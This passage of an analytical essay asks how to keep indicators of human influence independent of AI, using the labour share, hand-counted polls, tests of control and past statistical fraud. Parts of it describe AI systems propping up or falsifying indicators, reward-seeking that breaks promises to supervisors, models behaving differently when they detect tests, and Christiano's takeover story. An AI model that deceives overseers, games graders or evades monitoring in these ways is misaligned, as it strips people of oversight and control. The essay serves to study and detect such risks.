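It can also *prop up the measured quantity*. Suppose that in 2040 AI systems run most large companies, and the public demands new restrictions on AI whenever the labour share drops below 45%. To avoid this, the companies keep millions of people on good salaries in departments they don't need. Because the payments are real, auditors could choose pay records by rolling dice, check as many as they liked, and find no errors, even if the statistical agency used no AI at all.

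The labour share would still have stopped working as an indicator, because the companies would no longer depend on the people they pay. If all these employees went on strike, production would continue. Even a perfectly independent measurement of their pay would not reveal the problem, because pay records don't show whether pay still reflects influence.

Propping up an indicator costs real money. Each extra point of labour share takes one per cent of national income every year, while a false entry costs next to nothing. The employees can also spend what they receive, so they keep some command over resources even if they no longer have a say. The share of decisions made by people is far cheaper to prop up, since a company needs only enough staff to sign off on them.

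A system can also *change the subject* by drawing attention to a different indicator. The labour share remains accurate and available on a public website, but AI assistants and commentators persuade people that consumption per head is a better guide to how they are doing. Consumption per head will almost certainly look better in a booming economy, and the arguments for switching may be sound, since the labour share has well-known faults. The system needs some influence over public opinion, but it does not need access to any stage of producing the labour share or to alter the new indicator's data.

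### How selection can manage an indicator without intent

None of this requires a system that means to deceive anyone. Suppose AI systems decide staffing at a great many firms, and 1% of them happen to keep well-paid people in unnecessary jobs. Regulators leave those firms in peace, so each time firms replace their systems, the ones with this habit gain 20% on the others. The odds that a given firm's system has the habit start at 1 to 99, and after *n* rounds they are

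1.2<sup>*n*</sup>/99.

After 26 rounds, more than half of the firms have such a system. That takes 26 years if firms replace their systems annually, or half a year if they update them weekly. The habit can spread even if no system has information about why it spreads and nobody at the firms understands the cause.

Training works in a similar way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (usually an automated one) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an idea from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. A behaviour becomes more common at a rate proportional to how common it already is, multiplied by how far above average it scores. An equation derived from this rule predicted how much scores would improve across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79 between predicted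 and actual improvements.

A behaviour can even spread without earning any reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a toy experiment in which a trait had no effect on the score but tended to accompany actions that raised it. The trait became more common during training, and when the researchers reversed the correlation, it became rarer. A habit of describing bad news gently could spread among AI systems that write economic summaries because the best writers among them happened to share it.

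Blind selection has limits that a planner would not have. In the toy experiment, a trait could spread only if some action displayed it, so selection cannot favour a trick until some system happens to use it. Selection also acts only on results that affect which systems survive. The labour share would become such a result if a government began to restrict AI whenever the share fell. An indicator therefore comes under the most pressure when people start to use it for its intended purpose, as Campbell's law would predict.

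### Christiano's story of clean reports

In 2021 Christiano wrote a story about a society that works hard to keep its indicators accurate but fails. AI systems come to run factories, shipping, investment and much of defence. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment on its merits, so they judge by results, such as whether the money in their accounts grows.

The early failures are easy to recognise afterwards. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors and reports an excellent quarter without the revenue to match. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can still make messages from the city look normal. People respond by checking more widely and waiting longer before giving rewards. They penalise systems for frauds that come to light later, audit the auditors and install so many cameras that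 no one could tamper with them all. These repairs work for a time, and reports that show no problems are accurate.

Meanwhile machines build and install more and more of the sensors, and the rules that hold companies and drones to account become too complicated for anyone to understand. Watchdog systems still give warnings, and at first some of these lead to real changes, but eventually people can't tell true warnings from false ones. An auditor trained to be sceptical always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms people understand, while other auditors report that all is well, and people stop reacting to either. Finally, machines seize the sensors and data centres, make the records permanently show that everything is going perfectly, and stop or kill anybody who might interfere.

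Most of the story is about propping up, and systematic alteration comes only near the end. Before that, people are healthier and happier by every measure they have, and the measures are accurate. Yet they have already lost control, because they don't understand what the machines are doing and no country acting alone can stop them without becoming militarily irrelevant. A second set of indicators, collected entirely by hand, would have shown the same improvement.

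Christiano's story differs from his best forecast. It assumes that AI is somewhat harder to align than he expected, that society handles it more competently, and that things turn out worse anyway. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile of his expectations on each of these points. The story also assumes that AI systems keep pursuing what their training rewarded, which is outcomes that people will approve of in hindsight. If they had some other goal and behaved well only to gain power, he thought the failure would usually come earlier. The story fits a world in which AI goes from rather strange to overwhelming in about three years, which he thought was a bit fast. He considered a much slower version significantly less frightening, mainly because people would have time to solve the problems.

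In the comments, a reader asked why no inspection system would expose the plot and collect the reward. Christiano replied that if a system could demonstrate the danger in a way people understood, they would already have trained systems to explain such risks to them. The story therefore depends on plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after somebody has pointed out every catch. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his own view. Another reader suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international agreement to stop in time. Christiano thought this was feasible and possibly the easiest way to avoid the failure.

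His reply identifies the step on which the story most depends. People can understand a payslip that disagrees with the employer's tax return, even though a machine designed by other machines may be beyond anyone's understanding. The story is therefore more plausible for the safety of automated factories than for altered wage data. It remains quite plausible for a labour share that is accurate but no longer correlates with influence, because a warning about that would depend on an argument about leverage, and people could easily hear an equally good argument against it.

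### What a manager would need

To manage an indicator, one or more AI systems would have to meet most of these requirements:

- They know which indicator people rely on.
- They can affect its reading or the quantity it measures.
- They gain from a good reading.
- They keep the reading consistent with other evidence.
- Rival systems agree to keep quiet, or have their own interest in doing so.

The labour share is an easy indicator for systems to know about. Its definition and release dates are public, as they must be for people to rely on it. But models sometimes misjudge what people are measuring. OpenAI describes how a model can recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following every instruction, including dangerous ones. Blind selection, by contrast, does not require the systems to know anything about the indicator.

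A national figure is harder to move than a local indicator or a count of human decisions within a single firm. If a company that pays 1% of all American wages gave all its staff a 10% rise out of its profits, the labour share would go up by only about 0.05 points. To raise it by a full point, employers across the country would have to increase pay by about 2%. A system that codes or adds up the data could more easily alter the reported figure, because a single system may handle millions of records.

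Whether an AI system would gain from managing an indicator depends on the system's goals and on how people use the indicator. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats wanting reward as only one of a family of motives that would make a system do well in training. A system might instead want developers to deploy it, and would then gain from any figure that made people content to keep using AI. Redwood Research also thinks it is far from certain that training will produce such motives.

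The greatest obstacle to altering a reading is keeping it consistent with other data. If a system raised the reported share of wages in national income by one percentage point, it would have to lower the share of profits by the same amount, or total income would no longer match total spending, which statisticians estimate separately. The false wages would also have to agree with payroll taxes, household surveys and company accounts. Suppose there are ten such comparisons, and each has a 20% chance of exposing the fraud in any one year. If they are independent, the fraud has an 11% chance of going undetected for one year and about a one in 70,000 chance of going undetected for five. If one AI system handles all ten, they all depend on that system and may amount to a single comparison, in which case the five-year chance rises to 33%.

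Propping up pay avoids most of this difficulty because the payments are real. The manager then has to manage only indicators of something other than pay, such as whether a strike still stops production.

Rival systems are another obstacle. A trade union's AI would gain by exposing false wage data, and so might the AI of a company that had paid its taxes honestly. When a reader of Christiano's story asked why its AI systems seemed to be on the same side, he replied that they weren't and would compete constantly, much as the marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King would compete for customers. But he thought that if many of them preferred outcomes in which humans are deluded, they would tend to bring those outcomes about. He had no firm view on whether they would need to coordinate explicitly. Firms that all dislike regulation already have a common interest of this kind. Such an interest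 is a fairly weak basis for hiding an alteration, because one defector with two contradictory documents can expose it, but it may be enough for propping up an indicator, since there is no false document to reveal.

The requirements therefore count against premise 4 mainly where a system has to alter data that people can compare with other records. They make the near-total success that the strong conclusion depends on unlikely, unless most of the evidence passes through a few shared stages.

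### Do current models seek good scores?

Whether AI systems try to obtain good readings at all is partly an empirical question. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set adversarial Goodhart effects aside because its models were too weak to pursue such strategies, but warned that later models might be capable of them. By 2026, models were capable enough for researchers to test them for similar behavior.

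In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what their developers want or what they believe their grader will reward. Because the two usually coincide, the researchers created a conflict between them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

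A version from late in the training run broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader across 14 coding evaluations, though the strength of the trend varied. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during the run.

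OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences by 33 points on average, and by 86 points after training that rewarded cheating. Højmark and colleagues doubt that developers can easily train this tendency away, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward scores as well as one that shares its developers' aims.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. This was a course project, but it is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model seek its grader's approval.

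The difference might depend on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to explore the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Working out what the grader rewards helps on every kind of task, while a trick for one kind of task helps only there. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Teun van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, presents a general method for measuring such pressures. The method measures which features of training make a trait more or less common, so researchers can test explanations they had previously only argued about.

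According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, models outside these experiments also routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as writing code that passes only the known tests or playing down problems in their work, though they still do so somewhat incoherently. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, models often learned to exploit deliberate flaws in four kinds of training task without being told to. One of these flaws was a poor proxy measure. In 2026, AI agents also interfered with real evaluations.

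An experiment at Anthropic suggests that the habit is limited to situations where the model knows it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the most badly flawed tasks they could find. It learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the regular model at refusing ordinary requests for help with something harmful. Its refusals weakened only when the researchers told it that they would grade its response and made the grader clearly visible.

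### From a coding test to a national statistic

These results support part of premise 4. Some current models change their behaviour to get a good score, even against their developers' wishes, and more training can strengthen this tendency. The results provide much less evidence that such models could keep a national statistic favourable for years.

The grader in these experiments is close at hand, and the model's own work determines the score. To manage the labour share, a system would have to act through thousands of employers or a statistical office, wait for the official figure to show the result, and keep this up for years. A habit that helps with one coding task doesn't show that a model can do any of this. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in one setting but not another.

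The systems also have no particular incentive to influence the labour share, because it is not part of any score in these experiments, and the model Qi and colleagues trained behaved normally where no grade was visible to it. A ministry could unintentionally create that incentive by judging its AI advisers on whether the labour share rises. The published figure would then be their grade, and the easiest way to improve it might have nothing to do with how much influence workers have.

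## Which indicators could stay independent longest

Indicators based on things that many people see for themselves should stay independent of AI longest. A death, for example, is much harder to hide than a change to a statistic that exists only as a total in a database, because the dead person's relatives know about it. The table compares five kinds of indicator.

| Candidate | What it would show about human influence | Stages that can run without AI | Cheapest way to manage it | What would end its independence |
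|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct experience, such as reaching a human able to change a decision | Whether people can still correct decisions about themselves | All four for the person concerned, though AI may colour their interpretation | Hire friendly staff who can change only trivial decisions | AI voices that callers take for human ones |
| Hand-run counts, such as paper ballots and in-person interviews | Who won an election, or what people say they managed to change | Recording, analysis and local dissemination | Leave the count alone and influence the candidates or the questions | Nobody paying for or training the counters and interviewers |
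| Physical and vital quantities, such as electricity, land, births and deaths | Whether people still get what they need to live | Recording, simple analysis and local dissemination | Keep people fed, housed and supplied with power | Automated meters and registers with no human readers |
| Tests of control, such as giving an order or withdrawing consent | Whether people's decisions still change what happens | Recording and analysis, if the result is plain to see | Obey until disobedience is safe | Systems that can tell which orders people will check |
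| Records sealed before AI was widespread | How much influence people had then, and what they considered normal | All four, if people can still read the originals | Persuade people that the old figures no longer apply | Loss of the originals, or of the habit of consulting them |

### What people can see for themselves

People can notice a loss of influence through direct experience, without statisticians. For example, a woman whose disability benefit stops by mistake soon finds out whether any official can restart it. If more and more people could not find such an official, that would be good evidence of lost influence, because it would reflect outcomes and not just how much AI an office uses.

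Someone who calls a company to contest a decision can't tell whether her case is typical, and she may not know whom she reached. An AI voice may sound human, and a human may only have the power to waive small charges. A company that wanted good reports could employ a few hundred pleasant people and let them overturn decisions it didn't care about.

Paper ballots cover a whole country, and risk-limiting audits let people confirm the result without trusting any machine. The ballots show who won, but not whether the winner has any real power. An AI system could influence a government without tampering with the ballots, by advising all the candidates.

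Electricity and land use could indicate absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid people for both. Anyone can see a data centre on former farmland, and an inspector can read a mechanical meter by eye. If household electricity use per person fell while total use doubled, people would probably be losing the competition for energy. But supplying households takes a smaller share of electricity as the economy grows. If homes use 30% of a country's electricity today and total supply grows tenfold, with almost all the growth going to AI, the same amount of household power would be only 3% of the total. Even a system with little interest in people could give up that share to avoid alarming them.

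Death counts are probably the hardest of these quantities to falsify. In a country with 600,000 deaths a year, hiding a tenth of them would mean keeping 60,000 families, and their doctors and undertakers, from telling each other what they know.

Sealed records can't show how much influence people have now, but they can preserve a baseline, which would help with the drifting standards of normality described earlier. Two good US examples are the American National Election Studies (begun in 1948) and the General Social Survey (begun in 1972). *Public opinion trends in American society* (Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues, 2026) points out that such series can't be recreated once they stop, since nobody can go back and ask people what they thought in 1972.

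An AI system that altered the digital copies of an old survey could be caught if someone compared them with printed volumes in a library. Persuading readers that the old figures aren't comparable with new ones would be easier and safer, and sometimes the claim is true. People can no longer seal a record of 2021, but they could still seal one of 2026. It might include how many days a benefit appeal takes to reach a human and how many days people consider acceptable.

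### A poll of 1,000 people, counted by hand

Suppose a group of citizens wants to know how often people can get a decision about themselves changed. They choose 1,000 adults at random and send interviewers to their homes with paper forms. The interviewers ask each adult whether, in the past year, they asked a public office or a company to change a decision about them, whether they met someone with the power to change it, and whether that person changed it.

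The analysis is easy. Someone who turns over a form every ten seconds can count the answers to one question in under three hours, and a second person can repeat the count. If a share *p* of *n* people say yes, the margin of error (at the usual 95% level) is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The margin of error is widest when *p* is one half, where it is 3.1 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people. A person can work this out by hand, without AI or a computer.

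Many of the 1,000 won't have challenged any decision. If 400 have, and 240 of those met someone who could change it, the result is 60%, with a margin of error of 4.8 points. Next year's figure would have to differ by almost seven points before the group could be confident that anything had changed, so a slow decline would take several years to show, as it did with the labour share.

To save on travel, the group would probably interview 20 people in each of 50 areas. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so 20 interviews in one area provide less information than 20 scattered across the country. If answers within an area have a correlation of 0.05, the margin grows by a factor of

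√(1 + 19 × 0.05) ≈ 1.4,

which turns 3.1 points into 4.3. That is still good enough to distinguish a country where most people can get a bad decision changed from one where few can.

Interviewing in person keeps AI systems from answering. Druckman and colleagues consider bogus and AI respondents "virtually nonexistent" in face-to-face surveys. Online, the main protection is that cheating costs more than it earns. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that an expert who knew all the researchers' detection tests built an agent that the tests never caught. The agent cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1, so nobody would run it for the money. But someone who wanted to change the result could use 100 such agents among 1,000 respondents to move an answer from 50% to 55%. That would cost only about $620, plus the cost of getting the agents onto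 the platform.

The main expense of an in-person poll is finding people who will answer the door. According to UKRI's *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026), the British face-to-face part of that survey had a response rate of 28% by the end of January. At that rate, the group needs about 3,600 addresses to get 1,000 interviews. If each address takes three visits on average and an interviewer makes 20 visits a day, the fieldwork would take about 540 interviewer-days.

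Low response also causes errors that the margin leaves out. Let *r* be the response rate and *d* the difference between the people who answer and those who don't. The poll is then wrong by

(1 − *r*)*d*.

With a 28% response rate and a ten-point difference between respondents and nonrespondents, the error is 7.2 points, more than twice the original margin. A constant error would matter less for a trend, but response rates change. In the American National Election Studies they fell from 70% in 1976 to 33% in 2024, according to Druckman and colleagues. With the same ten-point difference, that fall alone would move the result by 3.7 points, even if nobody's experience had changed. Such errors do happen, as in the 2024 study, whose estimate of the presidential vote was off by about 5.7 points.

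The group also needs a list of addresses to sample from. An AI system that maintained the list could leave some out, as it could with the list of employers for a payroll audit. Interviewers could check for missing addresses by walking a few randomly chosen streets and comparing the homes they find with the list. In a country without a list they trust, they could choose areas on a paper map and write down every dwelling themselves, which would add weeks of work.

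Wording matters just as much. "Do you feel listened to?" would probably get more favorable answers than "Did anyone change the decision?", and a company with friendly but powerless staff would prefer the first question. An AI assistant drafting the form for the group might choose the gentler question without intending to mislead. Reusing the exact wording of an old survey avoids this and gives the group earlier results to compare with, but old surveys seldom include questions about decisions by AI systems.

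Finally, the result has to reach people who took no part. The group could post each area's tally on a local noticeboard, and anyone who collected all 50 could add them up. Most people would still hear the total through a feed or a search summary, as they do with official figures, but a sceptic could check at least one area's tally by walking to its noticeboard.

The greatest current threat to polls like this is the move away from in-person interviews, which has little to do with AI. The European Social Survey, which has 28 member countries, required in-person interviews until the pandemic. From 2027–28 it will use only web and paper forms that people fill in themselves, according to its *Data Collection*. It cites falling response rates, the effect interviewers can have on answers, a shortage of good interviewers in some countries, and improvements in the quality of self-completed surveys.

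The decision is sensible given the response rates, which in Britain were 39% for the self-completion part of the survey and 28% for interviews. People can also count paper forms by hand, but no interviewer sees whether a person or an AI system composed the answers. The European Social Survey is using both methods in 2025–26 so that researchers can estimate the difference between them, but that comparison can't measure the effect of AI systems that people later start using to fill in forms.

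### Why independence tends to cost relevance

The indicators that are easiest to keep outside AI, such as deaths, are mostly the least informative about disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think a state that had replaced its officials, police and judges with AI might have lower crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Its citizens could live longer while losing their say in how it treats them. A falling death rate would then be accurate and independent of AI, but it wouldn't be evidence that people still had influence. Birth rates are hardly more informative, since they rise and fall for many reasons.

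Something similar has already happened to opinion in the United States, without AI as the main cause. A researcher who followed only Americans' ratings of their income and health would have missed most of the decline in their sense of political influence. Their average rating of their family's income, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.92 in both 1972 and 2024. Their average rating of their health fell only from 3.02 to 2.87 on a four-point scale. But on a 100-point scale of whether people like them have a say in government and whether officials care what they think, the average fell from 67.8 in 1952 to 46.8 in 2000 and 22.1 in 2024.

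Questions about political say are a partial exception to the trade-off, because interviewers can ask them in person and people can count the answers by hand. But they measure only how much influence people feel they have. The score had fallen by 21 points by 2000, long before AI could explain the drop, and Druckman and colleagues suggest inequality, a changed media environment and demographic change as possible causes. The score could also be high when people have little influence, as it would be for Christiano's investors, whose advisers convince them that they are having an impact.

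The trade-off arises because anyone can see a death, a ballot or a field of solar panels, while influence concerns what would happen if people wanted something different. If a city's AI traffic system does what residents want every day, observers can't tell from watching it whether the residents control it or merely agree with it. To find out, somebody has to ask it for something it would not otherwise do.

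### Giving an order and seeing what happens

In a test of control, people make a decision and see whether it takes effect. A mayor might order the traffic system to close a busy road, a hospital might schedule its operations by hand for a week, or a company board might reject its AI adviser's plan and check a month later whether managers carried out the alternative. Workers test their influence when they strike, and citizens do so when they refuse to pay a tax. In many of these cases people can record the result themselves, for example by going to see whether the road is closed.

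*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that delegating decisions to AI is not yet disempowerment if people keep effective decision rights, can replace the AI, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. People could test these conditions by overruling a decision, moving an office's work to a rival system or to human staff, and changing a rule to see whether practice changes too.

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes how leaders may keep their formal authority but lose actual control as armies, police and bureaucracies automate. A failed test might look like his example, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens. Hardly any indicator could be more relevant, and the leaders could interpret it without statistical analysis.

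His example also shows how such a test can come too late. The leaders might panic and respond forcefully, but their response would depend on the same institutions and could fail in the same way. At that point, he writes, "the game may be up". People should therefore begin testing while they can still act on a failure, and begin where a failure would do little damage. For example, they could replace the system in one tax office before trying to replace it in the army.

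A test can also measure how long it takes to overrule a system, not only whether the system obeys. Suppose a city needs two days to overrule its traffic system in 2027, nine days in 2029 and 40 in 2031, each time for a plausible technical reason. Every order succeeds, but the trend suggests that the city is losing control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that longitudinal studies might detect disempowerment in armed forces before its worst effects. Keeping a record also matters because, as Christiano warns, people who are good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized one to alert them.

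A system may also obey only while people are testing it. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can already tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. Anthropic admits in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

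The size of the effect varies a great deal. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which Manodeep Ray, Vivek Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models everyday dilemmas. They also gave the models a rule to set aside a value such as sympathy, and a cue suggesting either that somebody might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The cues changed how often a model followed the rule by about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Several of the models were small or old, so the numbers may not hold for current ones.

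Models can also do worse when they detect a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved on a test of respecting warnings and in similar real programming work. All six did worse on the test, by 10 to 37 points. Their results seemed to depend largely on how they interpreted its purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they identified the purpose correctly, but only 22.8% when they took it to be resisting malicious instructions. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that an ignored order could sometimes be a misunderstanding, so people should repeat the order before drawing conclusions.

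It is harder for an AI system to obey only during tests if people give it orders they want carried out and roll dice afterwards to decide which ones to check. This is the same idea as publishing a voting machine's results before choosing which ballots to examine. If a system ignored 2% of its orders and people checked 100 at random, they would have an 87% chance of finding at least one it had ignored. The method works only if people can verify the outcome for themselves, as they can with an order to close a road but perhaps not with an order to change a system's software.

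Random selection can't help if a system obeys every order until it receives a particular one. Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to behave well until people could no longer recover from a widespread failure of automation. Obedience is therefore weaker evidence than disobedience, since it might mean that people are in control or only that the system wouldn't yet benefit from defying them.

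Knowing whether a system obeys now is still useful, because people can use its obedience while it lasts. The most informative test is to give the system an order it would have the most reason to resist, such as an order to shut down permanently and hand its work to people. If it complies, people also depend on it less. However, this test is expensive, and competition discourages it.

Withdrawal of consent could also become hard to interpret as an indicator. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and police can refuse orders, which gives rulers a reason not to antagonise the population those soldiers and police come from. If AI replaces them, that check weakens, and the state may also be able to predict protests and stop them before they begin. A year without strikes or demonstrations could then mean that people were content, or that nobody had managed to organise one. Anyone who had tried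 would know which was true, but others might not hear from them.

### Counting who can decide

Even a perfectly obedient AI system can control much of the outcome if it shapes the orders it receives, for example by preparing the three options from which a minister always chooses. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, have proposed a measure meant to capture this kind of loss of human control as well as more obvious kinds.

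Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, start from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter whenever they agree, whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are human.

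In a committee of five that decides by majority, for example, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. If AI systems take two of the seats, the three remaining humans can still decide anything together, and every minimal coalition includes at least one human. If AI systems take a third seat, they can decide anything on their own, and the two remaining humans need at least one AI vote to decide anything. Minimal coalitions have three members throughout, so the change is visible only in their composition.

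The size of the minimal coalition matters when people lose their seats and nobody replaces them. If a committee shrinks from five humans to one, its minimal coalition shrinks from three to one, although every remaining member is human. Moon and Boudreaux describe an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice.

AI agenda control, in which AI shapes the options people see, is the hardest case to count. Suppose an AI system reads 40 applications to run a hospital and passes five to an all-human committee. Every minimal coalition is human, so counting votes would make it look as if people have full control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this influence "practically invisible", because people don't know about the options AI has left out. But if the hospital kept all 40 applications, committee members could read a random few of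 the rejected ones and say whether they would have wanted to consider them.

A serious problem for the proposal is who would do the counting. Almost anybody with the rulebook and the minutes could count the votes on a formal committee. But a country makes millions of decisions, many of them outside any committee, and the obvious way to classify them all is to use AI. RAND is developing "agency audits" that governments, companies or researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. A company that audited its own model would have an interest in the result, as would a government that audited its own ministries. Independent researchers would be a better choice, but they would need access to the decisions.

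One solution is to count far fewer decisions and have people with opposing interests count them together, as rival parties do at an election recount. A trade union, an employers' association and an opposition party could draw 50 public bodies by lot and send people to find out who has the final say on which decisions. The list they draw from would need the same checks as the poll's address list.

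They would also have to look beyond official titles. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide and how wide the AI's authority is. A low override rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that nobody reads them. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes testing which is true by sending overseers cases they should flag and checking whether they do. If an official approves 45 of 50 obviously faulty recommendations, the position should hardly count as under human control.

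A commenter on that post objects that officials may notice a fault but act too slowly, or not act at all because they fear liability. The counters should therefore follow each planted case until someone corrects the decision. They would then be testing control as well as counting coalitions, and they would need officials who will let them put faulty cases into a working system.

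## What outside checks achieved when governments and firms managed their figures

Nobody has yet caught an AI system managing a national statistic, but governments and firms have managed many figures, and outsiders have sometimes caught them. They did so with consumer prices in Argentina, economic growth in autocracies, air pollution in Chinese cities, and exhaust emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars. Each time, they compared the official figure with a source its managers did not control.

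### When outsiders could measure the same thing

By 2006 Argentina's annual inflation had passed 12%, and subsidies and price controls failed to contain it. In January 2007 the government took control of the national statistics office, INDEC, and fired the people who computed the consumer price index.

Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, compared the office's later figures with prices on supermarket websites. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, his software recorded the price of every product at Argentina's largest supermarket chain and at one supermarket each in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The shops stocked about 20,000 products on average. He averaged the price changes within each category, such as milk, and in most countries gave each category its official weight. He then compared the result with the official index for the same kinds of goods.

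The other four countries show that the method works. Chile's inflation averaged 3.00% a year online and 3.19% officially, and even in Venezuela, where prices rose by nearly 30% a year, the two averages were within two percentage points. In Argentina, however, the online rate was 20.14% and the official rate 8.38%. Over the whole period, prices at the supermarket more than doubled, while the official index rose by 35%. Cavallo got similar results from a second supermarket and from a basket of 45 basic foods that matched the government's poverty measure.

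Argentina's official and online price series rose and fell together, which hints at how officials altered the figure. Cavallo built an index that grew at a third of the online rate, and it closely resembled the official one. He thinks officials probably left the individual prices alone and changed the totals at the end, because many employees handled the prices but only a handful saw the totals. If so, they managed the figure at the analysis stage. They could not interfere with his data because he collected it remotely, from pages that showed customers what they would pay.

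Volkswagen managed its emissions figures at the recording stage. Before a company can sell a car in the United States, it must show in a laboratory test that the car's emissions of nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful gases, are low enough. The car runs on rollers through a sequence of speeds that regulators publish in advance. According to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, supervisors realised in about 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that met strict new limits and still attracted buyers, and engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the published sequence. The software made cars clean their exhaust properly during the test but much less on the road.

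*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) tested three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on highways, city streets and mountain roads in California. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides, and a second emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third stayed at or below the limit except on hilly roads. Yet the two worst cars passed the standard test in the state regulator's laboratory. Both were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

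Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University warned that three cars were too few for general conclusions. They found a gap but didn't show what caused it. They could find it because the software checked for a laboratory test, and ordinary driving doesn't follow the test's published sequence.

### When outsiders had only a rough guide

Nobody can recalculate a country's GDP from outside, so *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP with the light that satellites record at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows. The comparison covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study.

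For the same growth in night lights, autocracies reported higher GDP growth than democracies did. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. Over 21 years, an economy that grew by 52% would appear to have grown by 75%. By official figures, only five of the 20 fastest-growing economies of the period were democracies. After his adjustment, ten were, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*.

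Martinez tested several reasons why autocracies might actually produce more per unit of light, including economic structure and electrification, and they did not account for the gap. An April 2018 draft of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?*, also reports that the gap was larger in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid, which are times when governments have more reason to exaggerate.

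A government could have faked the satellite readings only by lighting up a good part of the country. But the method can't show at which stage officials changed the figures, and an average across many countries doesn't prove that any one government lied. Democracies may also exaggerate their growth. A working paper by Ho Fai Chan and others, which also uses night lights, finds that overstating growth by 1% goes with a rise of about 0.5% in voters' support for the government. Martinez measures autocracies against democracies, so the 35% estimate is too low if democracies exaggerate too.

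In China, city officials managed the pollution readings, and the central government acted as the outside check. Since 2005 it has judged city leaders partly on environmental targets, which gave them a reason to report clean air. After declaring a "war on pollution" in 2013, it had nearly all cities install automatic monitoring stations.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported levels of PM10 (airborne particles small enough to inhale) just before and just after monitoring became automatic. The air had no reason to change that day, so a sudden jump would point to a change in the reporting. Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher. If the new readings were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low. Some of the jump could reflect differences between the old and new instruments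 rather than manipulation. Online searches for face masks and air filters also increased, which suggests that the earlier figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

### How the managers responded

Argentina's government at first argued that the samples behind other published inflation figures were small and unrepresentative. In February 2011 it sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail if they kept publishing. Most independent economists stopped, and seven provinces, all dependent on federal money, announced that they would no longer publish their own inflation estimates. Before taking over the official statistics office, the government had also tried to find out which shops its statisticians sampled, according to a timeline in *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo 2021). Cavallo worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,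 and Inflación Verdadera, the website he had set up for his figures, published an index for Argentina until February 2018.

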